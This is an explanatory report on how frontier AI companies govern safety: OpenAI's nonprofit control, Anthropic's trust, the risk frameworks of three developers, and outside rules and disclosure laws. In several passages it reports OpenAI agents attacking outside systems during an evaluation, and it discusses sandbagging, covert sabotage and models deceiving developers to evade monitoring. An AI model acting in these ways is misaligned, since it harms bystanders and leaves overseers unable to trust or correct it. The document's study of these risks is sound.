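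Structural risks receive much less attention because no single developer can solve them. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body has since addressed part of that gap.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company

A mission is more binding if someone can overrule executives who neglect it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help fund its research. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors.

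In November 2023, that board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode shows that a board can have full legal control of a company and still be unable to enforce a decision that its staff and main investor oppose.

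When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public cannot, even when the stated beneficiary is humanity.

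OpenAI accepted stricter terms because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. The most important one requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. Another lets the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards or halt a model's release.

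In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. Not For Private Gain, one of the critics, wrote in November 2025 that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

In September 2026, they assessed OpenAI's compliance with each of the main terms. Their findings on the terms most relevant to safety were as follows:

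| Term | Critics' finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant | It still holds the special class of stock that carries these powers |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule exists, but the Hugging Face incident casts doubt on how the company applies it |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
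| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | There was no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | To be determined | OpenAI met this term on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | To be determined | It had not yet published the first one |

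### Whether the committee can do its job

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has real power is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He reported no resistance from the company. The public does not know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what the company fixed in the meantime.

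The committee's power to halt releases is useful only if it learns about problems in time, and the Hugging Face incident raises doubts about whether it does. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Its members are part-time directors, and although the Foundation had hired people to give away money, the critics found no evidence that it had hired anyone to help the directors oversee the company.

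The company's descriptions of the Foundation do little to settle the matter. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". In November, OpenAI wrote that the committee "may" oversee decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That month it also confirmed that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, but did not make clear whether the committee had any part in that decision.

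Another concern is that nine of the 11 Foundation directors, all but Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the deal. These nine must protect the mission from the commercial pressures of a company they also help to run. The report card also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Such arrangements are hard to reconcile with the Charter's pledge to minimise conflicts of interest, whether or not they have affected a safety decision.

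Christiano's appointment adds expertise and independence. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on the committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stresses that these numbers are his personal belief and do not come from a model. He asks people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and not to take his joining as an endorsement.

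OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could supply some of that information. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to state when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, what it knew about the Hugging Face incident and whether its powers would survive a stock market listing.

California is relying on the courts as well as the committee. In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, but the suit suggests that Bonta, who negotiated the safety terms, no longer trusts OpenAI to put safety first.

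### Anthropic's trust and Google's conventional structure

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is made up of people who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would hold a special class of stock that let it elect some of the company's directors, rising to a majority as the company reached certain dates and fundraising milestones. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

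Anthropic's trust has less direct influence than OpenAI's committee. Trustees choose directors, who can overrule or replace executives, but the trustees cannot halt a model themselves. However, a board majority chosen by people with no financial stake could affect every company decision, not only those the company classifies as safety and security. The 2023 arrangement also let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this exception as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but it also gives investors a way to weaken the trust.

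Anthropic's plan to go public makes these details more important. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but that experts think it has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit is costly. The cost could be considerable, as Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque.

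Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional corporation. It has an internal council on AGI safety, led by Shane Legg, which makes recommendations, but no outside body has the legal power to enforce its mission. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding. Alphabet's established businesses can pay for AI research without an immediate need for outside investment, though its management decides whether to use that freedom for safety.

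Lévesque concludes that all three companies, despite their different structures, choose money over mission when the two conflict. This goes too far as a description of 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. But it is hard to credit the companies' special structures with either decision, because OpenAI has left its committee's role unclear, Anthropic's trust has no direct power over training, and both companies also had commercial and legal reasons to avoid another incident.

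## How company risk frameworks work

A company's risk framework assigns the work of looking for dangers in a model and reporting them. A board can stop a dangerous model only if someone has done that work. The twelve frameworks METR compared use different terms but share many components, and a typical one has nine steps.

### The common procedure

1. Choose the risks. Safety staff work out how a model could contribute to a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and company leaders decide which of these risks to track.
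2. Set thresholds. Staff describe what a model would have to be able to do before the harm became much more likely. Leaders approve the thresholds along with the rest of the framework.
3. Test the model. Evaluators measure the relevant abilities during development and before release. They often use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Outside specialists sometimes run some of the tests.
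4. Compare the results with the thresholds. A test only approximates what someone could do with the model in the real world, so safety staff weigh all the evidence instead of relying on one score.
5. Apply safeguards. Engineers and security teams add the protections that the threshold calls for.
6. Judge the remaining risk. Safety staff or an internal panel estimate how much harm could still happen with the safeguards in place.
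7. Decide. The chief executive, or another senior person or body, allows the model to go ahead, asks for changes or holds it back.
8. Publish. The company releases its main findings, usually without details that would help an attacker or a competitor.
9. Revise. Leaders update the framework as they learn more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised a review at least once a year.

Outsiders can supply evidence and criticism, but the company's own employees or directors make the decisions at every step. None of the three frameworks described below lets an outsider block a release.

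### A worked example: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic followed this procedure in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and earlier Claude models had needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 added a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights.

A model reached one threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

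Anthropic began preparing before it knew which model would need the extra protection. The policy's update history, published by Anthropic (2026), includes a plan from October 2024 for four layers of defence against misuse:

- Access rules would depend on who was using the model and why.
- Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would screen requests and answers in real time.
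- A slower set of classifiers would examine the model's answers more thoroughly afterwards.
- Staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's restrictions.

Anthropic then tested Opus 4. In one trial, described in the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Participants who used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, averaged 42%.

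These results were hard to compare with the threshold because the margins of error were wide and a good written plan is still far from a working weapon. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it. The policy required ASL-3 unless Anthropic could show that a model was below the threshold, so this uncertainty was enough to require ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic could still rule it out for Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2.

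Amodei, as chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the co-founder in charge of carrying out the policy as Responsible Scaling Officer, had the final say. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with classifiers meant to block sustained help with these weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls. One required two people to approve access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which would give staff more time to notice a thief copying the large files.

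Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. According to Anthropic, version 2.2 of the policy no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and employees with extensive access are hard to defend against. But if a company can relax a standard just before it has to meet it, the standard does not bind the company tightly.

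The Opus 4 decision is good evidence that an if-then commitment can work when the company has prepared its safeguards in advance. It provides much less evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back a finished model, because the safeguards were ready and the release went ahead.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The newest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025. It concerns harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

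- The risk is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is severe by the definition above.
- It is new, in that nobody could do the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI tracks three capabilities under these criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first version also covered persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage rules and its instructions for model behaviour instead. OpenAI also studies several other capabilities, called "Research Categories", but has not set thresholds for them. They include self-replication and sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use.

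The second criterion makes sense for a framework built on thresholds, because OpenAI cannot respond to a threshold if it cannot tell when a model reaches it. But it also means the risks hardest to measure get the weakest commitments. Sandbagging is a particular problem because it can make the tests for all the other risks unreliable.

Each tracked capability has a High and a Critical threshold:

| Capability | High | Critical |
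|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
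| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at High needs strong security during development. If the risk comes from use, it also needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Version 2 does not specify the safeguards for Critical. For all three capabilities, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them.

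To assess a new model, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset warning scores. Staff summarise the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

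If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, so it is more an adviser to management than a check on it. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check because the board can reverse a decision.

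*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, criticises OpenAI for not stating how certain it must be that its safeguards work. This is a serious gap, because two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimised a risk. The commentary also points out that only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. The framework separately allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

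### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is now out of date in important ways. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity while version 2 was still in force.

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The new version does not seem to have appeared. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training as work in progress, and the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new Preparedness Framework.

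OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.) Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

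OpenAI also wants its researchers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These changes address dangers during training, which version 2 covers in little detail below the Critical level. But OpenAI has announced them in separate posts, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which practices are firm commitments.

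OpenAI has also expanded its outside checks. Under version 2, it seeks independent tests only when it decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. In November 2026, it named four organisations as embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

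Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx argues that they have much less. Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

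### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the Opus 4 decision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment because Anthropic feared that a pause by one company could let less careful rivals set the pace. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

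The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Both sets of measures apply to four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
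- A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough skill at acting independently and covertly that they could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
- AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

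At the second threshold, Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much more demanding than its own plans. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that using a model or stealing its weights would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

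Anthropic expects this to require roughly level 4 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to resist most operations by the world's most capable hacking groups, including state groups. Anthropic has not promised to reach it unilaterally, but separate commitments would apply if it were confident that its competitors were also following the recommendations.

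The fourth threshold is defined unusually precisely. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares the speed of progress with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

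Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double in speed. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together, these have the same effect as 9 times as much computing power. Two such years have the effect of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so progress has doubled in speed when that 81-fold increase happens in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to achieve this, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

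If Anthropic waited until it had observed a full year at this speed, much of the danger might already have arrived. The definition partly addresses this by also counting a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen.

In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company at the time for racing toward AI that can build itself, so the activated part was probably the one on automated research.

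### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Version 3 relies on two kinds of document. In one, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It does not consider these goals hard commitments, but promises to grade its progress openly.

One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal is clear and useful, but Anthropic chose it, judged the result and would have broken no commitment by missing it.

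Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company states the overall risk from its models and explains why it considers the benefits large enough to justify it. The report can cover models the public has never used.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) works like a safety case. It first argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Next, it argues that known misalignment should do little harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In case this is wrong, it assesses whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Each layer offers some protection if an earlier one fails, but a model better at deception than Anthropic believed could weaken several layers at once. The report lists this among its limitations.

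This approach is more flexible than the old safety levels, because Anthropic can now respond to dangers nobody foresaw when it wrote the policy. However, judging whether an argument is good enough is harder than checking whether a company has installed a particular safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and would ultimately prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

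For now, outside reviewers play a smaller part. Anthropic plans to have at least one expert and disinterested outside party review its risk reports once it reaches the threshold for automated AI research. According to Anthropic, since version 3.2 of its framework, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review earlier and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The approval requirement makes it harder for management to choose a friendly reviewer. However, a critical review does not by itself stop a model.

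### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from 17 April. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harms that would be significant but not severe.

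Of the five critical levels, one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another covers help with high-impact cyberattacks. Two more concern AI research. The first of these applies when AI has substantially accelerated progress, and the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

A model reaches the fifth critical level, harmful manipulation, if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional severe, large-scale harm. Google calls this level exploratory because the research is so new. Its tests for the level include studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

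Google and OpenAI have taken opposite positions on a similar risk. OpenAI's criteria require a harm to be immediate or irremediable, so persuasion doesn't easily qualify. Google also believes that manipulation would do its damage more slowly and that society could defend itself, and so argues against very costly security. But it still tests models for the ability to manipulate.

Google sets a tracked level for misalignment instead of a critical one. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

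Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, so a model should cross it first. Crossing it leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. The gap between the two levels is meant to cover the time until the next full assessment, so Google may need to test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

For automated AI research, Google can also draw on records of its own progress. Tests for weapons risks need a margin for error because an outsider might put more effort into exploiting a model than Google put into testing it. But Google does not expect anyone else to try harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models.

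If a model reaches a critical level, staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. An internal body must then find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. For misuse, Google does not require this approval for internal use or further training, because it believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insiders. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires approval before high-risk internal uses, such as automating research or building security systems, but not before further training.

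Google recommends a security level for each critical threshold, up to RAND's level 4 for full automation of AI research. It can proceed with less if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches other companies' security for similar models. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's action adds to what exists anyway. This makes sense if a dangerous ability is already widely available, but if several companies reason this way, each can use the others' weak security to excuse its own.

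The framework is also vague about who makes the decision, referring to "the appropriate governance function" without naming the body or its members. Google involves outside experts where it considers this appropriate. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to tell the relevant government authorities.

### The three frameworks compared

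| | OpenAI (version 2) | Anthropic (version 3.4) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
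| Trigger | High or Critical capability | Four capability or usage thresholds, plus regular risk reports | Tracked or Critical Capability Level, with alerts before the critical ones |
| Required response | Safeguards before release at High; safeguards during development, or a halt, at Critical | Anthropic's own planned safeguards and a published argument about overall risk | Safeguards and an acceptable remaining risk; a safety case at critical levels |
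| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions | Company leaders, with regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Internal governance bodies that the framework does not name |
| Outside check | Tests when OpenAI thinks them warranted; embedded assessors under a separate programme | Review of risk reports at the automated research threshold, or if the trust requests it | Experts or governments when Google thinks it appropriate |
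| Models used only inside the company | Covered if an agent substantially advances the frontier; Critical safeguards apply to all | Included in risk reports; reviewed before internal use | Approval needed for high-risk uses at the research and misalignment levels, but not at the misuse levels |

The differences would matter most for a model that could do all of a company's AI research and that the company intended to use only internally. OpenAI would classify such a model as Critical and, under version 2, would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards and put them in place.

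Anthropic would have to meet its own plans for security, logging and alignment testing and publish an externally reviewed risk report, but it could continue development while doing so. Google would need a safety case and internal approval before using the model to automate research. It could keep training the model without that approval, as long as it judged the weights adequately secured.

As written, OpenAI's framework has the strictest rule for the most dangerous case, but OpenAI also decides when a model is Critical, what safeguards are sufficient and when to change the framework.

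## The case for rules set and checked from outside

The company that wants to release a model also writes the rules, arranges the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Advocates of outside control want somebody else to do some or all of this. Tests for dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results, and even an honest executive may interpret them generously when a release is worth billions of dollars. Anthropic could be cautious about Claude Opus 4 while sacrificing relatively little, because its safeguards were ready.

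Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, made this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf concludes that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of his fears, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in the company's way.

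Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That accusation has been harder to defend since November, when Amodei asked for legislation requiring outside testing and embedded evaluators. The point about revision has better support, because Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company had to meet it.

Another argument for outside rules is that AI development can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A customer who distrusts a model can refuse to use it, but Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, and neither did the Australian government. OpenAI's agents also targeted one of that government's websites, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). A developer has less reason to prevent an accident when bystanders bear part of the harm.

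Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, says recent cyberattacks show that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). He also blames governments for courting AI companies with incentives while the companies themselves warned that their products were dangerous.

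### Aviation, nuclear power and banking

In other industries that can harm bystanders, regulators make the final decisions about safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American manufacturer's new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. A nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose inspectors work at the plant. Government examiners work inside the largest banks, and regulators can fine a bank or order it to stop a risky practice.

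Outside control has failed in these industries too. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Both failures are arguments for a stronger outside check, but they also show that creating a regulator is not enough.

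The comparison with AI is imperfect because the FAA can draw on decades of crash investigations and engineering standards, while nobody has equivalent knowledge about frontier models. That gap makes aircraft certification hard to copy, since a certificate depends on knowing what a safe design looks like. Inspection is easier to adopt because an inspector can check whether a company monitors its agents before anyone agrees on how safe a model must be.

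### Pledges to governments

The weakest form of outside control is a promise to a government that has no power to enforce it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The one-page accord has four layers, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

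1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

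Eastland reports that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points out that the four layers add little to what the companies had already promised. It describes a separate commitment to meet regularly and agree on safety standards as more promising. Amodei had said that companies needed a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss pacing, and a lawsuit already accuses four of them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The accord might work as an informal waiver, though a court would not have to treat it as one.

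The White House has since added deadlines. Companies are to set up their internal teams and their partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and their controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

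The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are vaguer still. They grew out of a September meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland, followed by confidential talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The ten principles include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Some of the supporting detail is more concrete. According to Thesis9, the accountability principle would let people ask a human to reconsider a high-stakes decision about health, justice, education or security if AI played a part in it.

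LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories to the Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes such companies only as participants and says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. No organization will check whether anyone follows them. Their main use may be to embarrass a company that later does the opposite of what it endorsed, but someone outside the company would have to find out.

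### Disclosure laws

Disclosure laws help with that by requiring developers to publish their rules and report what goes wrong, while leaving most decisions about a model to its developer. The most important ones for frontier AI are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code, but the act still applies to it.

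| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a risk framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a risk framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce severe risks; give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents |
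| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes. A fine of 3% of its revenue for those nine months alone would be almost $1 billion. A single fine under SB 53 would hardly affect a decision about when to release a model, though the state penalties can add up over many violations, and a public finding of lawbreaking also does damage.

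The New York legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's.

Definitions can weaken a disclosure law as much as small fines can. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that one of the most serious AI incidents so far did not have to be reported.

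The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the same problem in its comments on a proposed federal framework. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the definition of an incident serious enough to report was still not settled.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company that is legally required to follow its published framework has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI released a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the new document shows how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

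A sceptic would see this as a way to keep the more demanding promises out of regulators' reach. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that its legal commitments were in the other document. OpenAI, however, says it put the relevant parts of its existing approach into a public document focused on specific legal obligations.

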